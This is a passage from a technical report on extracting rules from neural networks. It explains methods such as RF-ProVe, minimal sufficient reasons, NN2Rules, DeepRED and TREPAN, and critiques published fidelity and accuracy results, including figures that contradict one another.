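Marzari and colleagues accept a small error in exchange for speed. Their method, RF-ProVe, grows many shallow decision trees on random inputs labelled by the network. Each leaf that contains only the desired class becomes a candidate box, with one range per input. RF-ProVe then draws *n* new points from the box and discards it if any of them gets another class. If less than a share *R* of the box has the right class, the chance that all *n* points pass is below $R^n$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough to choose

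$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R}.$$

For *R* = 99.5% and $\delta$ = 0.1%, that means 1,379 points. The 0.1% applies to a single box, so testing a thousand bad candidates could let one through on average. Lowering $\delta$ to one in a million only doubles the number of points.

On networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, the average results were:

| Method | Boxes or pieces | Preimage covered | Wrong class inside | Time |
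|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

On a spacecraft-landing task, checking with new points cut the share of the space in the boxes that had the wrong class from 3.5% to 0.3%. Trees make the same mistake as REFNE did with its false rule about age, because a box with only a few cases can look pure by chance.

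A simple function can also provide both bounds if it stays close enough to the network. Suppose a readable function *g* always lies within $\varepsilon$ of the network's score *s*. Then for any threshold *t*,

$$\{x : g(x) \le t - \varepsilon\} \;\subseteq\; \{x : s(x) \le t\} \;\subseteq\; \{x : g(x) \le t + \varepsilon\}.$$

*Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) proves a theorem of this form for a learned model and the function it approximates. For a surrogate, $\varepsilon$ is hard to establish because the limit has to hold for every input, and checking a sample of inputs cannot guarantee that.

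### Minimal sufficient reasons

The exact form of feature selection starts from one case *x* and its answer *k*. A set *S* of inputs is a sufficient reason for the answer if

$$\text{for every } z \in X: \quad \big(z_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \;\Rightarrow\; M(z) = k.$$

A sufficient reason *S* is minimal if no smaller set inside *S* is also sufficient. A minimal sufficient reason is also called an abductive explanation. This definition allows no exceptions, whereas Anchors estimates from samples how often the answer stays the same.

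The standard algorithm needs a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a list of constraints or proves that there are none. It works as follows:

1. Start with *S* containing every input.
2. Choose an input in *S* and ask the solver for a case that matches *x* on the rest of *S* but gets a different answer.
3. If no such case exists, remove the input. Otherwise keep it.
4. Do this once for each input.

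The algorithm needs only one pass over the inputs. It keeps an input when the other remaining inputs cannot determine the answer without it, and removing more of those inputs later cannot change that.

Applicant H has an income of 20, a debt of 80 and an age of 25, and the model rejects them:

| Input tested | Values held fixed | Solver's result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | debt 80, age 25 | no approved applicant exists | remove |
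| Debt | age 25 | income 60 and debt 20 gets approval | keep |
| Age | debt 80 | no approved applicant exists | remove |

The minimal reason is the debt of 80. If the algorithm tests debt before income, it removes debt and returns the income of 20 instead. Both reasons are correct, but like Anchors, the algorithm returns only one per run.

Unlike REFNE, this algorithm needs no training cases and cannot produce a false rule about age. But its rules contain exact values, so "If debt is 80, reject" doesn't apply to someone with a debt of 79.

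#### Cost and length

Each step checks whether a counterexample exists, which is the NP-complete verification problem again. Producing one minimal reason for a model with *n* inputs takes *n* solver calls. Finding the shortest reason is harder, because there can be a huge number of minimal ones. Suppose a model answers "yes" when at least 10 of 20 on-off inputs are on, and a case has all 20 on. Any 10 of the inputs form a minimal reason, so there are 184,756 minimal reasons with 10 conditions each, and a reader would learn more from the statement "any 10 of the 20".

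Figures from Kotha and colleagues give a rough idea of the time needed for a real network. On the four digit classifiers mentioned earlier, their improved verifier proved that small changes could not alter the answer for 30 to 45 of 50 images, taking one to nine seconds on average. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so at that speed, checking each pixel to find one minimal reason would take between 13 minutes and two hours. This estimate is optimistic, because a sufficient reason lets the removed pixels take any value, and wider intervals are harder for the solver. If the solver runs out of time, the algorithm can safely keep the pixel it is testing. The result is still a sufficient reason, but it may not be minimal.

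### Widening a reason into ranges

An inflated explanation replaces the exact values in a minimal reason with ranges. The algorithm first selects the inputs as before, then moves the limits of each range outward as long as the solver confirms that the answer cannot change.

For applicant A, with an income of 80 and a debt of 10, the minimal reason contains both income and debt, so it covers only one of 10,201 combinations. The solver first keeps debt at 10 and confirms approval for every income from 50 to 100. It then allows that whole income range and confirms approval for every debt from 0 to 40. The resulting rule, "if income is 50 to 100 and debt is 0 to 40, approve", is the loan model's own rule. If the algorithm halves the remaining distance at each step, it needs about seven solver calls to find each limit on a scale of 100, and about 30 for the whole explanation.

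Inflated explanations combine the two strategies. Feature selection decides which inputs appear in the rule, and reverse engineering supplies their ranges. Each explanation is also a box that contains the chosen case and gives an inner bound on the preimage. This improves on both strategies, since REFNE depends on cut points set before the search, and RxREN takes its limits from whichever applicants are in the data.

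The order in which the algorithm widens the inputs still affects the result when inputs interact. For example, the model that approves anyone whose income is at least as large as their debt would approve an applicant with an income of 70 and a debt of 30. Starting from this applicant, widening income first gives incomes from 30 to 100 and debts up to 30. Widening debt first gives incomes from 70 to 100 and debts up to 70. Both boxes are correct, neither can grow further, and each covers 42% of the approved area. A box with incomes from 50 and debts up to 50 would cover 50%, but the algorithm would not find it. To describe the whole area, the algorithm would need many boxes from many starting cases, each with its own solver calls.

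### A complete list of rules

NN2Rules describes the whole network rather than one case. It relies on the fact that a ReLU unit is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. For each unit, the program lists the combinations of input values that produce each state, with the formula for the unit's output. It then merges the lists layer by layer to find the conditions under which the network's output is positive. The program accounts for every combination of input values, so the full list must agree with the network on all of them.

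In an example by Lal and Mithal, a network judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour and size. One hidden unit simplifies to

$$\max(0,\ 3 \cdot \text{red} + \text{medium} + \text{big} - 3),$$

where each word stands for 1 if it is true of the tomato and 0 if not. For a yellow tomato, the unit is off. For a red one, it is 1 if the tomato is medium or big and 0 if it is small. After adding the other hidden unit, NN2Rules returns "red and big, ripe" and "red and medium, ripe", with "not ripe" for everything else.

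A person would write one rule, "red and not small". NN2Rules produces more rules than necessary partly because each rule must mention the inputs in a fixed order without skipping any. If the loan model had three age bands and age came first in the order, its one approval rule would become three rules that differ only in age band. But the fixed order makes merging much faster. Without it, combining the lists of six units with 100 rules each could involve a trillion combinations, while sorted lists need only a few thousand steps.

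The method accepts only categorical inputs, so Lal and Mithal cut each numerical input into three intervals before training. The rules are therefore exact for a network trained on the intervals rather than the original numbers. EC-DT, the exact conversion by Nguyen and colleagues, accepts continuous inputs, but its conditions test weighted sums. Its running time roughly doubled with each additional hidden unit.

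Lal and Mithal tested NN2Rules on small networks with six units in one hidden layer and three in the next, and give no running times. They also shortened each list by dropping the rules that covered no training cases, and compared it with a simplified version of TREPAN:

| Dataset | Rules, full list | Rules, short list | Fidelity, short list | Fidelity, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 94.9% |
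| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.6% |
| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 95.1% |

The full list has a fidelity of 100% on every dataset, but at 12,802 rules it is too long for anyone to read. About 96% of the rules cover no one in the training data. These rules are true of the network, but many may describe combinations of age, education and occupation that rarely occur. The full list is also about seven times as long as a list of the 1,793 distinct training cases with a positive answer, though that list would not help with new people.

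Shortening the list reduces fidelity only slightly on the income data but more on the car data, where the short list does slightly worse than TREPAN. The loss is greater on the cases that the network gets wrong. On those cases, the short list agrees with the network 98% of the time for income and 93% for contraception, but only 53% for nursery admissions and 54% for cars. TREPAN agrees with the network on 88% of the nursery errors. The nursery network is right 98.8% of the time, so these errors barely affect overall fidelity.

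This is probably because a network makes many of its mistakes on combinations it never saw in training, and shortening the list removes the rules for those combinations. The list contains rules only for the positive class, so every dropped rule turns a "yes" into a "no". Someone who wants to find the network's mistakes therefore needs the full list and would have to search it with a program.

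## What the developers' own tests show

RxREN's developers tested it in 2012 on six standard datasets: iris flowers, breast cancer, hepatitis, diabetes, radar signals and German credit applications. The largest, German credit, has only 1,000 cases. They reported that RxREN produced fewer rules than other extractors and that its rules predicted more accurately. Neither result measures how closely the rules match the network.

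Chakraborty and colleagues also measured fidelity when they tested ERENNR in 2018. They compared it with Re-RX and RxREN on eleven datasets, using networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 30 units. Their main comparison used tenfold cross-validation, which divides the cases into ten parts and tests the rules on each part after extracting them from the other nine. ERENNR's rules were the most accurate on every dataset. They were more faithful to the network than RxREN's on eight datasets and less faithful on the other three (heart-attack patients, blood donors and brain recordings).

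RE-Re-RX's developers compared it only with Re-RX, the extractor it modifies. RE-Re-RX was more accurate on all six datasets and produced the same number of rules, but the developers gave no fidelity figures. RE-E-NNS, a later related method that extracts rules from ensembles, was more accurate than all four methods it was compared with on nine of twelve datasets, but had the highest fidelity on only five.

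The tests of ERENNR and RE-E-NNS share a dataset of 690 Australian credit applications. The table gives averages from tenfold cross-validation, with a dash where the developers report no figure:

| Method | Rules | Conditions | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-RX | 11.8 | 34.2 | 73.5% | 70.6% |
| RE-Re-RX | 11.8 | 33.6 | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| RxREN | – | – | 73.8% | 74.8% |
| ERENNR | 3.4 | 2.4 | 85.5% | 93.2% |
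| RE-E-NNS | 4.1 | 11.9 | 86.5% | 96.5% |
| Decision tree, no network | – | – | 87.0% | – |

The decision tree was trained directly on the true labels and predicted them better than any of the extracted rulesets did. Neither set of tests includes RxNCM or REFNE.

On this dataset, the shorter rulesets are also more faithful. *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles* found something similar on 25 datasets. On almost all of them, the simplest rules with the highest fidelity came from ensembles of decision stumps (trees with a single split). An ensemble of stumps is probably easy to copy with a few short rules, so this result may not carry over to neural networks.

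### Equal accuracy, unequal fidelity

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the extractors on a single split of each dataset, with 70% of the cases for training and 30% for testing. On the brain recordings, the network was right on 65.8% of the test cases, RxREN's rules on 65.3% and ERENNR's on 65.6%. Despite their similar accuracy, the two rulesets differed greatly in how closely they copied the network. ERENNR's rules agreed with it on 97.4% of the cases, and RxREN's on only 59.8%.

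The paper's other measures explain the gap. ERENNR's rules put all but 42 of the 4,494 test cases in the same class, and the network must have done nearly the same. RxREN's rules were better at recognising the rarer class, finding 61% of its cases compared with 2% for ERENNR's, but they did not describe how the network actually behaved.

No ruleset could have scored 100% on both fidelity and accuracy on the heart-attack test set, because the network misclassified one of its only 18 patients. RxREN's rules reproduced the mistake, so they had 100% fidelity and 94.4% accuracy. ERENNR's rules classified that patient correctly, which gave them 100% accuracy and 94.4% fidelity.

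On the Australian credit applications, ERENNR's rules classified 178 of 207 test cases correctly, three more than the network. They disagreed with the network on 29 cases. Because there are only two classes, either the rules or the network must be right in each disagreement, so the rules corrected 16 of the network's errors and made 13 new ones. RxREN's rules had the same accuracy as the network and disagreed with it on 8 cases. ERENNR's rules are more accurate, but RxREN's would be more useful to a lender who wanted to know why the network had turned someone down.

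Zhou describes the REFNE results behind the fidelity-accuracy dilemma only as "high" or "moderate", so they cannot go in the table above. Researchers at the time judged rules by fidelity, accuracy, comprehensibility and consistency. Consistency means that rules extracted after separate training runs classify new cases the same way.

Zhou proposed dropping fidelity from this list when the rules are meant to replace the network, and dropping accuracy when they are meant to explain it. He also argued that anyone who wants accuracy should use whichever technique predicts best, whether or not it involves a network. On the Australian data, the decision tree predicted best.

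A shorter and more accurate ruleset may therefore be a better replacement for the network without being a better explanation of it. The results RxREN's developers reported in 2012 could all be correct and still not show whether its rules are faithful to the network.

### When one answer is nearly always right

High fidelity can also be uninformative. In the blood donor test, 169 of the 225 people belonged to one class. The network put only three people in the other class, all correctly. A single rule that assigned everyone to the more common class would therefore have had a fidelity of 98.7%. ERENNR's rules reached 98.2% and RxREN's reached 99.1%.

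The same problem affects the US census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. ERENNR's rules were right on 76.7% of cases, compared with 76.3% for predicting that nobody does. They predict a high income for almost no one except people with a recorded capital gain of 99,999, the highest value in the data. The rules matched the network's predictions on 96.3% of cases (their fidelity), which suggests that the network also hardly distinguished between people and had learned little.

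Datasets with three or more classes need a further correction, because the accuracy figures are not the share of cases that the rules got right. The developers treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question. If the rules put a car in the wrong one of four classes, they give two wrong answers (for the class they chose and the class they missed) and two right ones. For *K* classes and a true error rate *e*, this gives

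$$\text{reported accuracy} = 1 - \frac{2e}{K}.$$

ERENNR's reported accuracy of 95.3% on thyroid patients, who fall into three classes, therefore corresponds to a true accuracy of 93.0%. Its rules do little better than assigning every patient to the largest class, which contains 92.6% of all the patients. RxREN's true accuracy on the same test is 92.4%.

RE-E-NNS reports 94.8% accuracy on a four-class car dataset, which corresponds to classifying 89.7% of cases correctly, but its fidelity is only 63.0%. If the accuracy and fidelity figures come from the same test cases, the lower bound on fidelity implies that the model behind the rules was right on at most 73% of them. The rules would then be more accurate than the model, which is good for someone who wants to replace it. But someone using them to explain the model would be wrong about its answer for more than one car in three.

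### FERNN against TREPAN

FERNN's results come from Al Iqbal's (2011) *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, which used FERNN and TREPAN as baselines for a new, competing extractor, HERETIC. HERETIC grows a decision tree for every unit in the network and merges the trees into rules. The networks had one or two hidden layers, with 6 to 20 units in the first. Al Iqbal ran the experiment 20 times on seven datasets and reported the averages, but gave no rule counts.

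FERNN was more accurate than TREPAN on six of the seven datasets and had higher fidelity on five. HERETIC had the highest fidelity on six. Al Iqbal trained the networks with a very steep activation function, which pushes each unit's output towards 0 or 1. This favoured HERETIC, because it treats every unit as either on or off.

A larger problem is that many of the fidelity figures are incompatible with the accuracy figures. The limits that the two accuracies set on fidelity also apply to averages over many runs, and if the network is always right, fidelity must equal the ruleset's accuracy. Several results break these limits:

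| Dataset | Extractor | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Possible fidelity | Reported fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA promoters | TREPAN | 94.8% | 85.4% | at most 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Congress votes | TREPAN | 96.4% | 90.2% | at most 93.8% | 95.1% |
| Heart disease | HERETIC | 87.8% | 85.3% | at most 97.5% | 99.1% |
| Monks 1 | FERNN | 100% | 97.5% | exactly 97.5% | 98.5% |
| Monks 3 | TREPAN | 100% | 95.4% | exactly 95.4% | 93.2% |

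Ten of the 21 fidelity figures fall outside the possible range, some only narrowly. Al Iqbal may have measured accuracy and fidelity on different cases or different networks, or the tables may contain errors. Either way, small differences between the extractors' fidelity scores mean little.

On the DNA data, FERNN's rules were more accurate than TREPAN's (91.7% against 85.4%) but less faithful (87.6% against 94.2%). This would be another good example of Zhou's dilemma, but TREPAN's fidelity score is one of the impossible ones. The highest possible value, 90.6%, would still leave TREPAN ahead, but its true score could be lower.

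### DeepRED: removing inputs before extracting rules

In *DeepRED* (2016), Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen tested their extractor on networks with two or more hidden layers, both with and without RxREN's removal of inputs. They knew of no earlier algorithm tested on such networks.

DeepRED works backward from the network's output. It uses C4.5 to grow a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer. For each condition in that tree, it grows another tree that uses the layer before to predict whether the condition holds. It repeats this until it reaches the inputs, then substitutes the rules of each layer into those of the next and deletes contradictory or redundant conditions.

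The developers compared DeepRED with a single C4.5 tree trained on the network's answers. They tried three settings for C4.5 and extracted rules from 10%, 25%, 50% or all of the training data. Before extraction they either kept every input or removed inputs until the network's accuracy had fallen by up to 5% or 10%, a much looser limit than RxREN's 1%. They stopped any run that needed more than 24 hours or 10,000 MB of memory:

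| Network's task | Inputs | Runs | Finished | Out of memory | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial I | 5 | 36 | 11 | 24 | 1 |
| Artificial II | 5 | 36 | 23 | 13 | 0 |
| Letters | 16 | 36 | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| XOR | 8 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Almost half of the runs failed. Memory usually ran out while DeepRED was merging many intermediate rules from the first two layers, which can happen even with five inputs. Every run that ran out of time had a large training set.

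#### What the removal changed

Zilke and colleagues counted the conditions in a ruleset rather than the rules. Using the 5% limit to remove inputs reduced the number of conditions in every experiment that allowed a comparison. The 10% limit usually reduced it further.

The developers published no running times, so the only evidence on speed is whether a run finished. In 8 of 13 comparisons, DeepRED finished only after removing inputs. It never finished on the digit data without this step, even though the task was only to tell a 1 from any other digit.

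The effect on fidelity varied. On the first artificial problem, the 10% limit gave both the shortest rules and the highest fidelity. On the digits it made fidelity much worse, and on the letters there was no clear pattern. The loss on the digits is unsurprising, because a network whose accuracy has fallen from 99.6% to 89.6% can agree with its original version on at most 90% of cases. The rules may therefore be extracted from a network that already differs noticeably from the original.

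The charts that compare these settings may also be mislabelled. Zilke and colleagues say only problems with unimportant inputs are shown in them, but the charts include Artificial I, which uses all five of its inputs according to the paper's formulas. The formula for Artificial II leaves out one input.

#### DeepRED and the single tree

The single tree did better on Artificial II, which a decision tree can represent easily, while DeepRED's best ruleset did better on Artificial I, which involves comparing inputs with each other, and needed fewer conditions. More training data did not reliably help DeepRED, and often lowered its fidelity on the letters and Artificial II.

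The largest difference was on XOR with eight inputs, where the answer depends on whether an odd number of inputs are on. The single tree never did better than guessing on new cases. DeepRED reproduced the network perfectly from 150 of the 256 possible cases. Its ruleset had 128 rules of eight conditions each, the shortest possible in this form but far too long to read comfortably.

DeepRED needs fewer cases because each of its trees has to learn only a small step. A network with four inputs can compute XOR on the first pair, then on the second pair, and then on the two results. Four of the 16 possible examples are enough to show every combination within each pair.

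But Zilke and colleagues built the XOR network by hand, with hidden units that divide the problem into steps. A trained network may spread the same calculation over many units. In *Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks*, González (2017) trained deep networks on known logical functions and checked how well the extracted rules recovered them. Reducing the number of connections in a network and pushing its units towards their highest or lowest outputs each made extraction much easier. Both changes involve retraining, so they don't help someone who has to explain a network as it stands.

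### Weaknesses in the comparisons

Several developers chose baselines closely related to their own method. RE-Re-RX's only baseline was its predecessor, and RE-E-NNS's four main baselines were all Re-RX or its relatives. Outperforming these methods does not show that a ruleset is better than an ordinary decision tree. Chakraborty and colleagues did include decision trees, some trained on the true labels and others, called surrogates, trained on the network's predictions. On nine of eleven datasets, ERENNR was more accurate than the trees trained on true labels. For the surrogates, they report accuracy but not fidelity, so their results don't show whether ERENNR copies a network better than a simple surrogate does.

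The choice of settings also favoured ERENNR. On the Australian data, its developers tried four pairs of thresholds for support and error and kept the pair with the highest accuracy on the test cases. That pair gave eight rules and 86.0% accuracy. The other three pairs gave accuracies between 76.8% and 83.5%, below the 84.5% that both the network and RxREN scored on the same split. Choosing the thresholds on separate data would have given a fairer estimate.

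The developers' significance tests cover accuracy only. Across all the datasets, ERENNR's advantage over RxREN has a *p*-value of 0.083, above the usual 5% threshold. The baselines' scores also vary between tests. Re-RX's accuracy on the census data was 77.1% in ERENNR's tests and 82.5% in RE-E-NNS's, a larger gap than many of those between the extractors.

All these results are old. DeepRED's digit network, the largest in its tests, had about 7,900 weights and biases. Work on RxREN's family continued at least until July 2024, when *Symbolic Interpretation of Trained Neural Network Ensembles* combined RxNCM with ensembles to improve RxNCM's classification performance. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested newer methods, including RaMiCo, RF-ProVe and, for tree ensembles, FIRE and TreeExtract. Recent tests of REFNE, FERNN and DeepRED are hard to find.

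## An independent comparison on fifteen datasets

In 2021, Vilone and Longo tested RxREN, RxNCM and REFNE, none of which they had developed, on the same neural networks. For comparison, they added two surrogates, TREPAN and C4.5Rule-PANE, which copy the network with a decision tree. All five extractors work only by querying the network.

Their 15 public datasets are much larger than the ones RxREN's developers used. The smallest describes 12,330 visits to shopping websites, and the largest describes 581,012 plots of forest in Colorado. The datasets have 3 to 54 inputs and 2 to 26 classes.

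Each network had two hidden layers with between 2 and 256 units per layer. Before training, Vilone and Longo dropped inputs that correlated strongly with others and added artificial cases of the rarer classes, so that the network would not fit only the common ones. They trained five networks per dataset, each on a different four-fifths of the data, and ran the extractors on the network that performed best on its remaining fifth.

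They scored every ruleset on eight measures. Three are fidelity, accuracy and coverage, as defined at the start of this report. Two more are the number of rules and the average number of conditions per rule. The sixth is robustness, the share of cases whose answer stays the same after a little random noise changes the inputs. The seventh is the share of classes that at least one rule names. The eighth is overlap, the average share of cases to which both rules in a pair apply.

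### TREPAN and C4.5Rule-PANE

Both surrogates learn from the network's answers and choose each split in the tree by its gain ratio. If a share $p_k$ of the cases in a group *S* has answer *k*, the entropy of the group is

$$H(S) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

which is 0 when all the answers agree. For a split that sends a share $w_j$ of the group to each part $S_j$,

$$\text{gain ratio} = \frac{H(S) - \sum_j w_j\, H(S_j)}{-\sum_j w_j \log_2 w_j}.$$

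The numerator measures how well the split separates the answers, and the denominator stops the tree from favouring splits into many tiny groups. For the eight loan applicants, the gain ratio is 0.58 for splitting debt at 47.5 and 0.38 for splitting income at 42.5, so the tree splits on debt first.

C4.5Rule-PANE runs C4.5 on the same kind of enlarged dataset as REFNE uses, but without REFNE's limit of three conditions.

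TREPAN grows its tree where the tree copies the network worst. For each node *n*, it estimates the share of cases that reach the node and the tree's fidelity on those cases, and it expands the node with the highest value of

$$\text{reach}(n) \times \big[1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\big].$$

The split on debt puts the three applicants with large debts in one node. The loan model rejects all three, so that node scores 0. The other five of the eight applicants have smaller debts, and the model approves four of them. Their node scores 5/8 × 1/5 = 1/8, so TREPAN expands it next.

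Five applicants is a small number to base a split on. When too few cases reach a node, TREPAN invents more that pass every test on the path to it, and gets the model's predictions for them. An invented applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 20 would show that the income cut belongs above 45, whereas a tree grown on the eight real applicants puts it at 42.5. TREPAN draws each input from its distribution in the data, so common values come up often. But it draws the inputs separately, so the combinations can still be unrealistic.

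A TREPAN node can also test whether at least *m* of *n* conditions hold, such as any two of "income at least 50", "debt at most 40" and "age at least 30". Expressing that test as plain if-then rules takes three rules with two conditions each. TREPAN stops expanding a node once all the cases there almost certainly get the same answer. It also stops growing the tree at a maximum size, which Vilone and Longo set to 15.

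### Fidelity and size

The table gives the fidelity of each extractor on six contrasting datasets and its average over all 15:

| Dataset | RxREN | RxNCM | REFNE | TREPAN | C4.5Rule-PANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 92.5% | 92.5% | 81.9% | 92.5% | 94.2% |
| US census income | 69.7% | 29.9% | 47.7% | 90.0% | 97.9% |
| Connect 4 | 22.3% | 76.1% | 2.3% | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| Forest cover | 5.2% | 46.5% | 46.0% | 44.8% | 77.0% |
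| Space shuttle | 77.5% | 12.1% | 18.7% | 92.6% | 99.6% |
| Chess endgames | 22.0% | 12.5% | 0% | 23.1% | 32.9% |
| Average of all 15 | 46% | 41% | 39% | 70% | 87% |

C4.5Rule-PANE had the highest fidelity on every dataset, and TREPAN came second on most. RxREN beat REFNE on 12 of the 15. TREPAN's rules were 81.0% accurate on the census data. A separate test by Lal and Mithal gives this result some support, as their simplified TREPAN was 84.5% accurate on the same task, compared with 85.4% for their network.

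The rulesets differ even more in size. Each cell below gives the number of rules, with the average number of conditions per rule in brackets:

| Dataset | RxREN | RxNCM | REFNE | TREPAN | C4.5Rule-PANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 8,467 (1.6) | 3 (12.3) | 2,885 (14.6) |
| US census income | 4 (1) | 2 (1) | 822 (2.0) | 9 (4.6) | 1,152 (16.5) |
| Connect 4 | 7 (1) | 2 (1) | 3 (3.0) | 9 (4.0) | 7,115 (18.8) |
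| Forest cover | 18 (1) | 2 (1) | 103,187 (2.0) | 9 (3.8) | 150,534 (20.9) |
| Space shuttle | 1 (1) | 3 (1) | 22,028 (2.5) | 2 (6.0) | 9,466 (17.3) |
| Chess endgames | 1 (1) | 11 (1) | 0 | 9 (17.8) | 24,769 (16.1) |

C4.5Rule-PANE's ruleset for the forest data contains about 3.1 million conditions. Reading one condition per second without a break would take 36 days. Its ruleset for the chess data has almost as many rules as there are positions (28,056), yet its predictions still differ from the network's on two-thirds of the positions.

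### One answer for every case

RxREN produced between 1 and 18 rules per dataset, each with a single condition. On 13 of the 15 datasets, all of its rules name the same class. Those rulesets cover at least 98% of the cases, so they assign almost every case to that class.

For such a ruleset, fidelity is weak evidence of the quality of the rules. The credit card dataset is used to predict whether customers in Taiwan will fail to repay their debts. RxREN's one rule gives every customer the same prediction, so its fidelity of 92.5% is the share of customers for whom the network makes that prediction. TREPAN's three rules, with an average of 12 conditions each, have the same fidelity. C4.5Rule-PANE's fidelity is 1.7 percentage points higher, but it uses 2,885 rules.

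Fidelity is very low when the rules assign every case to a class that the network rarely predicts. On marketing data from a Portuguese bank, RxREN put every customer in a class that the network predicted for only 7% of them, so its fidelity was 7%. Putting every customer in the other of the two classes would have given a fidelity of 93%. TREPAN's fidelity was 97%, with two rules of one condition each.

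The Connect 4 results are the clearest example. The task is to predict whether the first player will win, lose or draw from a given position. RxREN, RxNCM and REFNE each assign one outcome to all positions, and their accuracies (24.6%, 66.4% and 9.6%) show that each assigns a different one. The accuracies are therefore the shares of the three outcomes in the data and should add up to 100%. They add up to 100.6%, so the test cases probably differed slightly. The fidelities of 22%, 76% and 2% measure how often the network predicts each outcome, not how well the extractors explain the network.

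These rulesets can also look robust, since noise in the inputs cannot change a constant output. RxREN's robustness is 99% on the credit card data, and REFNE's is 100% on the chess data, where it has no rules.

Vilone and Longo attribute the poor coherence of RxREN's and RxNCM's rules to both extractors analysing each input separately. The size of the datasets probably makes this worse, because a few unusual cases among tens of thousands can stretch a range across most of the scale. A rule whose only condition is such a range then applies to nearly every case.

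### Missing answers and wrong answers

REFNE produced thousands of rules on nine datasets, but its rulesets often leave cases without an answer. On seven datasets, they cover fewer than half of the cases. A missing answer counts as a disagreement, so low fidelity can mean that the rules are wrong or that they don't apply. Dividing fidelity by coverage separates the two, because it gives REFNE's agreement with the network on the cases it does answer:

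| Dataset | Coverage | Fidelity | Fidelity on covered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 1.0% | 1.0% | 100% |
| Room occupancy | 69.9% | 69.6% | 99.6% |
| Space shuttle | 19.1% | 18.7% | 98% |
| Avila Bible | 33.5% | 24.9% | 74% |
| US census income | 100% | 47.7% | 48% |
| Person activity | 35.0% | 3.1% | 9% |
| Connect 4 | 100% | 2.3% | 2% |

On the shuttle data, REFNE's rules nearly always match the network when they give an answer, and their fidelity is low almost entirely because they leave some cases uncovered. The census rules cover everyone but disagree with the network more often than they agree, even though there are only two classes. On the activity data, which record people's movements with body sensors, the rules match the network on 9% of the cases they cover, which is no better than guessing at random among the 11 activities.

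By this measure, REFNE beats RxREN on 10 of the 14 datasets where REFNE produced any rules. The comparison favors REFNE, because RxREN answers nearly every case, while REFNE answers only those that fit one of its rules. Someone who needs to explain a specific case may still prefer an extractor that gives no answer to one that gives a wrong answer. On the bank data, though, REFNE would help with only one customer in a hundred.

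REFNE's checks should have prevented its Connect 4 result, because a rule is supposed to pass only if the network gives the same answer for every case the rule covers. The three rules together cover every position, so at least one covers a third of them or more. The ruleset matches the network on only 2.3% of positions, so that rule can match it on at most 7% of the positions it covers. Either the implementation differs from this description, or it checked the rules on cases very different from the test cases.

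### Settings, networks and inconsistent figures

REFNE's poor results may be due in large part to how Vilone and Longo set it up, particularly their replacement for ChiMerge. On the activity data, REFNE produced 33,507 single-condition rules from only four inputs. Each rule needs its own value or interval, so the replacement must have cut the sensor readings into tens of thousands of pieces. If the coverage figure refers to the whole dataset, each rule covers fewer than two cases on average. A rule based on so few cases can easily pass REFNE's test by chance, as the false rule about age did in the loan example.

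They chose a fidelity threshold of 50% for REFNE because it left REFNE with rules on 14 datasets and kept the number of rules fairly low on most of them. They did not tune REFNE further, to avoid improving some measures while worsening others. This treats the extractors alike, but the results describe only one setting of REFNE and may not show its best performance.

Every rule that their version of RxREN produced on the 15 datasets had only one condition. This is also puzzling, because the original can produce rules with several conditions, although pruning can reduce a rule to one. These results are therefore weak evidence about rules that combine several ranges.

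Some of the networks had learned very little. The network that used brain recordings to predict whether a person's eyes were open was right on 55.3% of the validation cases, and always giving the more common answer would have scored about 55%. The chess network scored 34% and the activity network 44%. An extractor can still copy an inaccurate network, but the network's answers may follow no pattern that a few rules can express. Vilone and Longo write that 12 of the 15 networks classified more than 70% of cases correctly, but only ten did so according to their validation figures.

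The accuracy figures for networks and rules do not always refer to the same cases. On a dataset of skin colours, C4.5Rule-PANE's rules were 90.2% accurate and matched the network on 99.6% of cases, so the network's accuracy on the same cases must have been between 89.8% and 90.6%. But the network's validation accuracy was 98.2%.

The figures for TREPAN have a more serious problem. On the occupancy data, where the task is to tell from sensors whether a room is occupied, TREPAN is reported to have two rules that cover every case and name a single class. They are right on 99.3% of cases, so 99.3% of the cases would have to belong to that class. But RxREN's rules also name only one class, and they cover 98.4% of the cases and are right on only 75.5% of all cases. At least 22.9% of the cases must therefore belong to the other class. The same contradiction appears on at least three other datasets.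 The count of TREPAN's rules or classes is probably wrong for these datasets, and its rulesets may be larger than the paper reports. This weakens the authors' view that TREPAN offers the best compromise between simple and coherent rules.

### Why the statistical test found no winner

Vilone and Longo concluded that no extractor was consistently better than the others. They based this on the Friedman test, which ranks *k* methods in each of *n* comparisons and checks whether their average ranks $\bar{R}_j$ differ by more than chance would explain:

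$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12n}{k(k+1)} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left(\bar{R}_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2.$$

For each dataset, they ranked the five extractors on all eight measures and treated the measures as repeated comparisons, so an extractor's strengths on some measures offset its weaknesses on others. C4.5Rule-PANE, for example, ranks first for fidelity but usually last or second-last for the number of rules. In this test, the extractors differed at the 5% level on only one dataset, credit card default, where REFNE did worst.

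They also ran the test on all the datasets together and obtained a statistic of −1,414 with a *p*-value of 1. This must be an error, because the formula adds up squares and cannot give a negative result.

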